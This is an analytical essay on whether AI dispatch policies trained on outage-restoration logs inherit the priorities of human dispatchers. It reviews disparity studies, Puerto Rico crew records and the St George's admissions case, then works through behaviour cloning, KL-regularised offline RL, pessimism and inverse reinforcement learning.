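While Lim and colleagues emphasize the grid and its surroundings, An and Kim (2025), in *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice*, emphasize restoration. They studied 18 months of daily outages by zip code in California, Texas and Georgia, including those during storms, wildfires, heat and cold. Densely populated areas generally had shorter interruptions, as one would expect if crews reconnect the most customers first. But Black, Hispanic and low-income communities had more severe outages than white and high-income communities of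 similar density.

Comparing waits among places of similar density is more informative than comparing waits across all places, because it accounts for one of the main rules dispatchers follow. An and Kim also found slower restoration in minority communities, and little evidence that hazard exposure or past underinvestment explained the disparities.

Ruling out other causes in this way is less persuasive, because a lack of evidence for a cause does not exclude it. Exposure does seem to matter for hurricanes. Guikema and colleagues (2025) modelled outages from tropical cyclones and found higher risks for Hispanic, non-white and low-income populations. Slow restoration may also reflect difficult repairs rather than low priority. Lim and colleagues similarly argue that An and Kim could not separate weak infrastructure from restoration priorities.

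*Unequal resilience* (Liévanos and Horne, 2017) used one American utility's database of outages from 2002 to 2004 to compare two explanations for differences in outage length, institutional bias and staff following standard rules that have uneven effects. Disadvantage among American Indian residents was correlated with average outage length, which suggested bias. In models that allowed for similarities between neighbouring areas, however, the factors that most consistently explained outage length were how close an area was to a hospital, how many customers were downstream of the fault, and the season.

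Under standard restoration procedure, dispatchers are supposed to consider hospitals and the number of customers, so the utility's staff look more like the rule-follower than the loyalist. The study covers only one utility, more than 20 years ago, and does not show that the rules were fair. But it does show how a racial correlation can shrink once researchers account for what the dispatchers were supposed to consider.

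### Studies that do not find the expected gap

Richards, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state*, found no consistent social pattern in outage length between 2018 and 2021. They divided 20 counties into 23 areas by utility and calculated the average minutes without power per customer each day. Their model estimated separately whether an area had any outage on a given day and, if so, how large it was.

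Poverty and limited English had irregular associations with how often outages occurred, but no significant association with how long they lasted. Outages were longer in areas where more than 23% of adults had a disability, but the association with disability was not significant overall, and it disappeared when Richards and colleagues added eight utilities with less complete data. Wind and rain had much more consistent effects.

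*Power Outages and Social Vulnerability* (Kagiliery, 2026), a master's project at Duke University, found that race and income were significant indicators of shorter outages in North Carolina, contrary to most earlier work. Kagiliery used ordinary regression, which Ganz and colleagues rejected for their own data because neighbouring counties' outages were related. Kagiliery also warns that the data's resolution was a limitation. The result still deserves some weight, because Ganz and colleagues' one negative estimate was for Isaias, which affected only North Carolina in their data, although that estimate was not significant. These two uncertain results do not establish a reverse gap, but they are a reason not to assume that findings from the Gulf Coast apply everywhere.

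| Study | Setting | Unit | Outage data | Main associations with duration or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | 8 hurricanes, 2017–2020 | County | Utility reports | Longer with socioeconomic vulnerability |
| Lim and colleagues | 30 hurricanes, 2012–2024 | Census tract | Satellite | Slower with housing and socioeconomic vulnerability |
| An and Kim | Three states, 18 months | Zip code | Daily outage data | Slower in minority communities |
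| Liévanos and Horne | One utility, 2002–2004 | Block group | Utility's own database | Hospitals, customers downstream and season |
| Richards and colleagues | Washington State, 2018–2021 | Part of a county | Utility reports | Wind and rain, no consistent social factor |
| Kagiliery | North Carolina | Census tract data | High-resolution outage data | Shorter with race and income |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from studying different kinds of outage. In Washington, the main analysis included 23,597 area-days with some loss of power, but only 310 of them passed the industry's threshold for a major event. On an ordinary day, a utility may have enough crews to repair every fault at once, so priorities make little difference until a hurricane creates a queue of repairs.

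The measures also differ. Richards and colleagues used average minutes per customer, which combines how many people lost power with how long they waited. The average is five minutes whether 1% of customers lose power for 500 minutes or 10% lose it for 50. Ganz and colleagues stopped timing each county's outage when 5% of customers were still without power, so their measure misses the longest waits.

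The size of the area studied matters because rich and poor neighbourhoods often share a county. A county study can find longer waits in poor counties even if every dispatcher treats neighbourhoods alike, because the utilities there have fewer crews. It can also miss a utility that neglects one side of town. Tract studies partly avoid these problems, especially when they compare tracts within one utility's territory, as Lim and colleagues did.

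Each data source also has its own errors. Richards and colleagues checked the utility reports collected by PowerOutage.us against federal records. The reports included nearly all the major events, but missed one because the connection to a utility's data was offline. Customer counts were a bigger problem. A common method of estimating them from census data gave 3,526 customers for Ferry County, while the utilities reported 5,153. Errors like this distort outage rates most in small counties.

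Satellites do not depend on utilities' reports, but they measure outdoor light, not electricity in homes. A street may look restored because it has generators, or dark because its residents have evacuated. Clouds also hide some areas. Lim and colleagues excluded 18.6% of their observations because brightness data were missing, and the excluded tracts ranked slightly higher on the minority theme.

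The method can work well in cities. Shah and colleagues' estimates for Austin had a correlation of 0.94 with the local utility's counts by zip code, and in Houston they detected 73% of the map squares where ground sensors had recorded an outage. The estimates were much worse in sparsely populated counties, which emit too little light to measure reliably.

### Crew records from Puerto Rico

The closest record to a dispatch log comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane María left the whole territory without power in September 2017. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues obtained the dates and locations of 18,614 crew deployments by the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, the public corporation that ran the grid. Opposition mayors had accused the government of favouring towns that supported its party. The utility's officials told the researchers they had followed priorities set before the hurricane, according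 to Good Authority's *Hurricanes may not discriminate, but governments and utility companies do*.

The records partly support the officials. Crews reached addresses within two miles of a hospital almost eight days sooner than other addresses, and urban areas much sooner than rural ones. But crews also arrived about 2.5 days sooner in municipalities where the governor's party had won the last election, after accounting for hospitals, urban density, social vulnerability and rough measures of damage. Poverty is unlikely to explain this difference, because poorer areas tended to vote for the governor's party but generally waited longer.

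Social vulnerability had a larger association with waiting. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues adapted the American index to Puerto Rico, where nearly everyone is Hispanic, so the usual definition of a minority would not distinguish between neighbourhoods. Going from 0 (least vulnerable) to 1 (most vulnerable) on their scale was associated with waiting 17.5 more days for a crew. In San Juan, the affluent Condado area waited less than 40 days on average, while the nearby Luis Llorens Torres public housing project waited more than 100.

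Both results are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The 2.5-day difference is small compared with the average wait of 91 days. The regression also counts every deployment as a separate observation, although the difference depends on how 78 municipalities voted. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues point out that 62% of deployments after day 150 went to municipalities that had not supported the ruling party. This is weak evidence of neglect, because their appendix shows that opposition municipalities received about 59% of all deployments.

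The 17.5-day figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model includes both the overall vulnerability index and the four scores that make it up, so the figure describes what happens when the index changes but those scores do not, which could hardly happen in a real neighbourhood.

The main gap in the evidence is again the lack of a direct measure of damage. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues used wind speed and nearby flooding as substitutes, and neither was significantly associated with when crews arrived. The substitutes are probably too crude, though the utility may have ignored damage when it scheduled crews. They also measured the time to every deployment, not just the first one in each place. A neighbourhood that needed five visits over four months would therefore have a long average wait even if its first crew came early.

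Political favouritism is still a reasonable explanation for why crews reached some places earlier. The ruling party appointed the utility's executives and could remove them, and no standard restoration rule includes votes as a criterion. The longer waits in vulnerable areas have more possible explanations, including remoteness, older equipment and repeated repairs. Even with a record of crew movements, the reasons for longer waits are harder to establish than the waits themselves.

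### From unequal waits to a dispatcher's priority

In the original two-district example, each repair takes a day and the crew starts in A 90% of the time, so customers in B wait 0.8 days longer on average. Now suppose the repair in B takes 2.6 days and the dispatcher tosses a coin to decide where the crew starts. When the crew starts in A, A waits one day and B waits 3.6. When it starts in B, B waits 2.6 days and A waits 3.6. The averages are 2.3 days in A and 3.1 in B, so the gap is still 0.8 days even though the dispatcher has no preference.

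Equal waits can also be misleading. If the repair in B takes only half a day, starting there always saves customer-days, because A's customers lose less by waiting for the short repair than B's would by waiting for the long one. But a dispatcher who started in A two times out of three would produce the same average wait in both districts. A study of outage lengths would find no disparity, even though the dispatcher gave A more priority than efficiency justified.

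| Repair in A | Repair in B | Crew starts in A | Average wait in A | Average wait in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 90% | 1.1 days | 1.9 days | 0.8 days |
| 1 day | 2.6 days | 50% | 2.3 days | 3.1 days | 0.8 days |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 67% | 1.17 days | 1.17 days | None |

The definition of a restoration disparity covers only comparable damage, so it excludes the coin-toss case, where the repairs are very different. The published studies can only approximate this definition. They adjust for wind, customer numbers and land cover, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show how long each repair should have taken. A measured gap is a good reason to investigate a utility, but it does not show that premise 1 is true.

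Crew logs would help most if they recorded when the utility assigned each crew and when the crew arrived and finished. Researchers could then separate the wait for a crew from the repair time. They would also need to know about the damage and any blocked roads or missing parts, because a dispatcher may sensibly postpone a job that nobody can yet complete.

Maps of the feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, would show how many customers each repair could reconnect and whether another repair, such as one to a substation, had to come first. Lim and colleagues had only public maps of utility territories, which do not show these connections.

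The records should also include what the dispatcher knew at the time, such as the number of requests from each district, which often sets the order of repairs in Tallahassee. Researchers could then examine cases where a free crew could have gone to either of two similar repairs, and check whether one district came first more often than the counts would predict. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence of a priority, although the dispatcher might still have had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

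Utilities have detailed data on how their grids perform, as an article in The Conversation about the hurricane research points out, but they rarely share detailed outage and restoration records. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues could get such records because Puerto Rico's courts require the government to be open with data on matters of public interest, and the electric utility was a public corporation.

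## What imitation and offline learning copy from the behaviour policy

Outage records rarely show why one district waited longer than another, but training requires only the situations and the decisions. Premise 2 of the inheritance argument is that training reproduces the pattern in the log. Whether it does depends on the training method and on a few settings that engineers usually choose for reasons unrelated to who waits.

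### Cloning the dispatchers

Behaviour cloning penalizes the policy for each logged decision, and the penalty is larger the less probable the policy made that decision. The usual formula, which engineers call log loss or cross-entropy, is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log π(decision i | situation i)

Here n is the number of logged decisions, and π(decision i | situation i) is the probability that the policy assigns to the decision the person made in situation i. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the loss.

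In the two-district example the situation is always the same, so the policy comes down to one number, the probability p of starting in A. The 90 starts in A and the 10 starts in B give

loss = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), so the loss is smallest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.325. A coin toss would have a loss of 0.693, and a policy that started in A 99% of the time would have a loss of 0.470, because it gives so little probability to the ten starts in B. The best clone therefore matches the split exactly, and customers in B still wait 0.8 days longer. The loss has no term for waiting, damage or motive. The loyalist, the egalitarian and the rule-follower left identical logs, so all three produce the same clone.

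Many systems change the probabilities before acting on them. If a dispatcher's screen has to recommend one district, the simplest choice is the most likely one, so 90% becomes 100% and the gap grows to a full day. The gap in this example is 2p − 1 days, so it grows most when the original habit was weak. Dispatchers who started in A 55% of the time would have caused a gap of only 0.1 days, perhaps too small to notice. A policy that always takes the most likely decision would increase that gap tenfold, to a full day.

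Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) recommend this step in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They sort patients with rheumatoid arthritis or sepsis into groups according to how doctors treated them. In its simplest form, their policy then gives everyone in a group the group's most common treatment. They describe this as standardizing common practice and see it as a way to use the combined expertise of many clinicians. It also makes the policy easier to evaluate, because the log contains many cases in which doctors did what the policy recommends. Their policies had higher estimated values, on average, than current practice in both diseases, although the researchers say they cannot guarantee an improvement.

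Standardizing is well justified when the less common decisions are noise. If the inputs cover everything that matters to treatment, the patients in a group are medically alike, and differences in their treatment reflect only their doctors' habits. Dispatch logs are less likely to include everything that matters to the decision. The ten starts in B may have been on days when somebody phoned about a neighbour on a ventilator, and a policy that always chose A would discard those decisions. Matsson and colleagues also describe a version that picks whichever of the few most common treatments has the best average outcome. That version could choose B, provided the log recorded the outcomes that made B urgent.

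### Inputs that stand in for the district

Designers who worry about favouritism may delete the district's name from the log before training. In the original example this changes nothing, because district A always has more outage reports. A clone that starts in the district with more reports has the same loss, 0.325, as a clone that uses the name.

An imperfect stand-in can still pass on the dispatchers' preference for A. Suppose the engineers delete the names and the report counts, and the log shows only which of the two faults is nearer the depot. The nearer fault is in A in 80% of cases. The dispatchers ignored distance and started in A 90% of the time, so they went to the nearer fault in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. A clone that matches this rate will start in A in 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64% of cases. The deletion therefore reduces the gap from 0.8 days to about 0.3. But if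 the clone always takes the most likely decision, it goes to the nearer fault every time and so starts in A 80% of the time.

More inputs make the problem worse. Suppose the log also shows which fault has the newer equipment and which has more smart meters, and that each of these fields points to A in 80% of cases, independently of the others. A policy that follows the majority of the three fields will start in A 89.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the dispatchers did. Real outage records have many more than three fields. Engineers could delete every field that differs between the districts, but the policy would then have no basis for choosing between faults, and could not tell a hospital's supply line from a street of holiday homes.

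Sometimes a stand-in predicts decisions better than the attribute itself. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990 in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*. The Independent reported on what appears to be the same research, which found that having a European surname predicted getting a place better than ethnic origin did. One likely reason is that selectors read the name on the form. Removing ethnicity from a program's training data but leaving surnames in would have kept the better predictor of the selectors' decisions.

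### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, studied how he and his colleagues decided which applicants to interview, then wrote a program to do the same. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 both the program and the human assessors screened the applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

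In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found that it discriminated against women and people with non-European names. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that the application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and women lost three points on average. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a government minister telling Parliament that the school had accepted the findings and revised its procedures.

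Franglen wrote the program's rules by hand, without machine learning, and adjusted them until its results resembled the panel's. Behaviour cloning makes the same kind of adjustment automatically by minimising a loss. The program's gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's, and the BMJ editorial concludes from this that the program reproduced the panel's prejudice and added none.

That is probably right, but the correlation does not prove it. About a quarter of applicants got an interview. If 60 people were wrongly denied one and 60 others took their places, the bias changed about 120 decisions out of 2,000, or 6%. The school had already accepted a mismatch of about that size between the program and the panel. A program with no bias, or with twice as much as the panel, might have matched the panel's decisions almost as well. Better evidence comes from Franglen, who told an earlier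 internal review that the rules on names and birthplaces came from data on past admissions. He also said, correctly for most applicants, that the rules would make only a marginal difference.

By the definition used here, the priority was only partly hidden. Franglen knew about the rules, but many of his colleagues did not know what the program contained. The commission criticized both them and those who knew and failed to report it. Investigators could read the written rules, whereas a modern network trained on the same decisions would contain no line that deducts 15 points. IEEE Spectrum points out that discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught because it had put its own into a program. The school admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most of its London rivals. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at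 Westminster Medical School, where the selectors' priorities may have been worse and left nothing to inspect.

The commission recommended that application forms start asking about racial origin. This was sensible, because nobody can compare acceptance rates between groups without knowing who belongs to which, though the BMJ editorial calls it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them. Similarly, a utility that deletes district names can't check afterwards whether district B still waits longer.

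### Why offline learners stay near the log

Cloning copies the dispatchers by design. Offline reinforcement learning optimises for reward, but most methods also push the policy towards the logged decisions, so it can keep the dispatchers' habits even when they do not increase reward.

A learner can badly overrate decisions that nobody took. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a factory that can run a job on any of three machines. The log records a reward of −3 for the first machine and −5 for the second, and has no record of the third. A learner trained on only these poor results may rate the third machine best, although it is the worst. Because the learner can't try the third machine during training, the mistake stays in the policy until somebody uses it.

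*Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes two common remedies. Engineers can keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, or they can lower the estimated value of decisions that the log does not support. Both are reasonable, but they also preserve the dispatchers' habits along with everything else in the log.

The first remedy can also go wrong when several people made the decisions. If half the drivers in a log go round a flooded field to the north and half to the south, a policy that stays close to their average will drive into the water. Chen and colleagues call this constraint conflict, and reduce it by giving more weight to logged actions already near the current policy. Their method had the best score on five of nine simulated robot tasks. The weighting determines which habit the learner follows without testing whether that habit is a good one.

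### The log as a second reward

For a single decision, the pull of the log has an exact formula. Let b(a) be the behaviour policy's probability of decision a, π(a) the new policy's probability and r(a) the reward. A common method chooses π to maximize

Σ π(a) r(a) − β × Σ π(a) log(π(a)/b(a))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the behaviour policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows quickly when the new policy gives high probability to decisions that were rare in the log. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

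The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximizing under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − β log(π(a)/b(a)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(a), and combining everything that is the same for all decisions into one constant, gives

π(a) = b(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / constant

This is a maximum because the KL divergence is a convex function of π. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, start from the same formula, with η in place of 1/β. When decisions are sequential, the expected total future reward replaces r(a), and the calculation becomes harder.

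Because b(a) equals exp(log b(a)), the result can also take the form

π(a) ∝ exp((r(a) + β log b(a))/β)

The learner therefore behaves as though each decision earned its stated reward plus β log b(a), a second reward that is higher for decisions more common in the log. Nobody designed this second reward with districts in mind, but in the two-district log it favours A by β × log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2β.

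Suppose the designers decide that starting in B is worth 1 unit more than starting in A, perhaps because more people in B depend on medical equipment. With β = 1, the odds of starting in B are (0.1/0.9) × e¹ = 0.302, a probability of 23%. The policy still starts in A 77% of the time, even though the designers prefer B. It starts in B more than half the time only if exp(1/β) is greater than 9, which requires β below 0.455.

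| β | Crew starts in B | Extra wait in B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0.8 days |
| 2 | 15% | 0.7 days |
| 1 | 23% | 0.5 days |
| 0.455 | 50% | None |
| 0.25 | 86% | −0.7 days (A waits longer) |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | −1 day (A waits longer) |

Designers may not realize how much depends on β, which has the same units as the reward. Suppose B's advantage is one customer-day. An engineer tidying up a file could convert the log to customer-hours without changing β. The advantage would then become 24 units, and B would go first almost every time.

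If the reward is total customer-days, as it might well be, the two orders score the same. The exponential terms then cancel, and for any positive β, however small, the policy puts A first 90% of the time and B first 10%, as in the log. A learner with no KL term would have no reason to prefer either district. Training is therefore least likely to correct an inherited priority when following it makes no difference to the stated reward.

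A decision that never occurs in the log has b(a) = 0, so multiplying by b(a) gives it zero probability. If the crews had started in A all 100 times, this policy would never start in B, whatever the reward.

### Pessimism

The second remedy, called pessimism, lowers the estimated value of poorly recorded decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, contrasts it with the optimism of learners that can experiment. Those learners raise their estimates for unfamiliar decisions, which encourages them to try those decisions. An offline learner cannot try them, so it subtracts a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. As a result, it avoids poorly recorded decisions even if their true value is high.

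Ji and colleagues analyse an algorithm that uses both remedies, adapted from one in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025). It averages the rewards recorded for each decision, subtracts a penalty and puts the result into the KL formula. The penalty is

√(4 × log(2 × situations × decisions / δ) / N)

where N is how many times the decision occurs in the log and δ is the accepted risk that the estimates are off by more than the penalty. With one situation, two possible decisions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.44 for starting in A, which happened 90 times, and 1.32 for starting in B, which happened ten times.

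Rewards in this analysis run from 0 to 1, so B's advantage can be at most 1. Even if the advantage estimated from the log were exactly 1, the difference in penalties would cut it to 0.12. With β = 1, B would then go first 11% of the time, barely more than in the log. The dispatchers' habit affects this result twice, through the probabilities and through the number of examples.

More data in the same proportions can remove the effect of pessimism, but the effect of the KL term remains until someone lowers β. With 10,000 cases, the penalties shrink to 0.04 and 0.13, and B goes first 22% of the time. With unlimited cases, that figure rises only to 23%.

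Researchers accept these drawbacks because pessimism gives a useful guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly. Without pessimism, the log would have to cover every policy. This is reassuring for a hospital or a utility, but the guarantee is strongest for policies that resemble what people already did. Ji and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a decision and the log's. That ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for always starting in A, and 1/0.1, or 10, for always starting in B. Their bounds imply that the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this ratio, so supporting B takes about nine times as many records as supporting A.

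### Good results from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) reported striking evidence that a log can outweigh a reward. They trained about 16,000 policies, mostly on simulated robots, and deliberately gave many of them wrong rewards. Some learners received zero for everything, some random numbers, and some the true reward with its sign reversed, so that success counted as failure. The researchers then scored each policy with the true reward.

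The hopper, one of the robots, has a single leg and must move forward as fast as it can without falling. The half-cheetah only has to run. The appendix to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports the scores below for an algorithm called ATAC, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Log | Logged behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
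| Hopper, one policy of medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, several policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, one policy of medium skill | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 |

On the first log, a learner rewarded for doing badly scored more than twice as high as the behaviour it learned from, and higher than a learner with the correct reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the learner's pessimism and a peculiarity of the data. Each hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the robot stayed up and kept moving in the long recordings. A pessimistic learner treats anything beyond the recorded situations as very bad. It can stay within them for long only by not falling, which in this log usually means hopping forward. They call the tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct, and the tendency of good behaviour to last longer in the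 log a positive data bias.

The other two rows fit the explanation. The second log comes from several policies and covers many ways of staying upright, some much better than others, so the learner needs a correct reward to choose between them. Half-cheetah recordings all have the same length whatever the robot does, so staying within the data gives no advantage, and learners with wrong rewards do little better or worse than a clone.

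The learners with wrong rewards had a little help from the true one, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each log and reward and kept the one with the best true score. Most of these settings varied the degree of pessimism. The result also depends on the algorithm. On a log from a two-legged walker of medium skill, CQL, another popular method, scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward.

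Later work shows the same mixture. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), patients label the data to show which outcomes they prefer, and some labels may be wrong. When the researchers deliberately reversed labels, performance fell significantly only once all of them were wrong. They suggest that pessimism kept the policy near the demonstrator, whose aims were probably close to good glucose control anyway. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), labels of zero affected the BPPO algorithm least and affected CQL and a similar method, IQL, significantly more. The researchers' explanation is that CQL and IQL build each estimate on earlier ones, so errors can accumulate.

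A policy that follows a competent demonstrator despite bad labels is good for someone with diabetes. The same robustness is a problem for a utility that wants to correct its dispatchers, because the policy can keep their habits even when trained on a new reward. The appendix to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that offline learners may pick up racial or gender bias from data, and that engineers cannot easily remove it by relabelling the data with a different reward. This is an inference from robots, since Li and colleagues did not test it on human decisions, but the KL formula gives an independent reason to expect something similar.

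The survival instinct would not by itself keep crews in A, because ten starts in B are enough to put that decision within the data. It would matter if the records of those starts broke off early, for example because supervisors stepped in whenever a crew set off for B and finished the job by telephone. Every complete record would then begin in A, and starting in B would lead to situations the log does not cover. A sufficiently pessimistic learner would avoid B even with a reward that favoured it. Anyone investigating the policy would therefore have to check how records end, as well as what dispatchers chose.

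### Leaving the demonstrators behind

Offline learners can also improve on the behaviour in their logs. In the second row of the table, the logged behaviour scored 15.0 and the learner with the true reward scored 101.5. The log came from several policies, so it showed the results of many different actions, and the learner could use the reward to identify the good ones. Premise 2 fails for that learner, which kept very little of the average behaviour in its log.

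Van Remmerden and colleagues found something similar in a problem closer to dispatching. Their learner assigns jobs to machines in a factory so that the last job finishes as early as possible. They trained it on schedules made by simple rules, by a more sophisticated search method and at random, and it matched or beat the methods that had produced its data. Random data is usually the worst to train on for robots and video games, but here it was often the best, even better than data from the search method, because it covered more of the possible choices.

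They give two reasons for the difference. Every schedule for a given factory problem has the same number of steps, so good schedules do not last longer in the log, and the length bias that helped the hopper cannot arise. The reward also matches the goal exactly, because each step subtracts the increase in finishing time, and these losses add up to the quantity the learner should minimize. The learner still includes a penalty against unsupported decisions, so a learner can depart from its demonstrators while keeping that penalty, but only if the log and reward are strong enough to overcome it.

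In the two-district example, with B worth 1 unit more, β = 0.1 is enough to send the crew to B almost every time, despite the 90–10 log. But a β that low can also make the policy follow noise in the log. Suppose the districts are really equal and the recorded reward varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1. With only ten starts in B, chance will often make B look better or worse by about 0.33. If B looks better by that much, the policy sends the crew there 76% of the time when β is 0.1, and 13% of the time when β is 1. Engineers who choose a large β are usually guarding against this error, and they are right to do so when the log is small.

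Better coverage would reduce the need for that choice, but better rewards alone would not. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) divides a learner's shortfall into a part due to uncertainty about rewards, which more labels can reduce, and a part due to the log, which stays fixed. A utility cannot send crews out at random after a hurricane to improve its log, but it could toss a coin whenever two repairs would save the same number of customer-days. In the two-district example, this would leave the total customer-days saved unchanged and split the second day's wait equally between the districts, and the log would soon contain as many starts in B as in A.

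The reward is harder to get right in a city than in a factory. Everyone in the factory can agree that finishing earlier is better, and the simple rules that produced the training data did not favour particular jobs. In the city, a reward based on total customer-days cannot penalise a preference for A, and one calculated from outage reports would reinforce it. To train the policy not to copy the dispatchers' priority, the designers need a reward that counts the extra wait in B, and they are unlikely to write one unless they already suspect that the priority exists.

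## Inferring objectives from demonstrators who err

Designers can try to infer a hidden priority from the log, usually with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). This is difficult because dispatchers' decisions depend on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and the log contains only the decisions.

An analyst therefore has to assume something about how people choose. The simplest assumption, that they always choose what is best by their own standards, fits the two-district log badly. A dispatcher who chose this way would have started in B ten times out of 100 only if the two orders were equally good. A common alternative, which Skalse and Abate describe as a form of noisy optimality, is that people can make any available decision but make the better ones more often.

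### The reward behind a 90% share

The usual formula for noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, is

P(decision a | situation s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after decision a, including the reward from later decisions. The sum covers every available decision a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and when β is large the person almost always chooses the best option.

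The two-district example has only one decision, so Q is simply the reward r. Dividing the probability of starting in A by the probability of starting in B gives

0.9 / 0.1 = exp(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

With β = 1, starting in A is worth ln 9 (about 2.2) more than starting in B. Because the log has only 100 decisions, the true difference could plausibly be from 1.5 to 2.9.

The log does not determine β. A dispatcher with β = 10 and a reward difference of 0.22 would also start in A 90% of the time. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a wrong β does no harm by itself, because it rescales the whole reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A wrong β would matter if the designers then added their own term to the reward, such as a bonus for starting in B. A bonus of 1 would outweigh a difference of 0.22 but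 not one of 2.2.

The calculation so far only restates the 90% share in different units. To learn what the dispatcher cares about, the analyst has to specify what earns the reward, and the loyalist, the egalitarian and the rule-follower from the earlier comparison each suggest a different answer. The egalitarian trusts the reports, and starting in A saves 160 reported customer-days. A reward of 2.2/160, or about 0.014, per customer-day saved therefore fits the log.

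| Dispatcher | What earns the reward | Starts in A, logged cases | Starts in A if the reports were 320 and 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist | 2.2 for starting in A | 90% | 90% |
| Egalitarian | 0.014 per reported customer-day saved | 90% | 75% |
| Rule-follower | 2.2 for starting where there are more reports | 90% | 90% |

All three rewards fit the log equally well. As the last column suggests, a more varied log could identify the egalitarian, but only if dispatchers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The egalitarian would then choose A less reliably when the reports are closer together, because starting there would save only 80 reported customer-days. If the ten starts in B instead came from a muddled instruction that reverses one decision in ten, the egalitarian would still start in A 90% of the time, and the analyst would mistake the egalitarian for a rule-follower.

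### Many rewards for one policy

The loyalist and the rule-follower want different things but happen to act alike. This is the older and better understood kind of ambiguity in IRL, where several rewards lead to the same policy even when the analyst knows exactly how the person plans.

Some of it is trivial. Adding 10 to every reward, or doubling every reward, changes no decision. Other changes are less obvious. Suppose a crew can drive straight to district B or first collect a part from the depot. Future rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones, by a factor γ = 0.95 per step. Now add 95 to the reward for going to the depot and subtract 100 from the reward for driving on from there to B. The deduction comes one step later, so at the outset it counts as 0.95 × 100 = 95, and the two changes cancel. A dispatcher with the new reward behaves exactly like one with the old reward. The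 general form of this change, called potential shaping, is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation and Φ can be any function of the situation. In the example, Φ is 100 at the depot and zero elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate found that, under all the standard models of behaviour, this kind of ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used in the environment it was inferred from, because every reward that fits the demonstrations works equally well there. They found no such guarantee for a new environment. If a utility inferred a reward from its old logs and used it after rebuilding its network, it could therefore get decisions that none of its dispatchers would have wanted.

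More observation can reduce this ambiguity. Someone who could watch a perfectly rational dispatcher work on many different networks would eventually rule out every reward except the true one and those that differ from it only by a constant or a change of scale.

### Many explanations for any policy

The egalitarian's preference for A, unlike that of the other two, comes from a false belief about who has lost power. To allow for such errors, Armstrong and Mindermann separate a person's reward R from their planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses as well as their reasoning. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. The analyst knows π and wants to recover R.

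They prove that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For the proof, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

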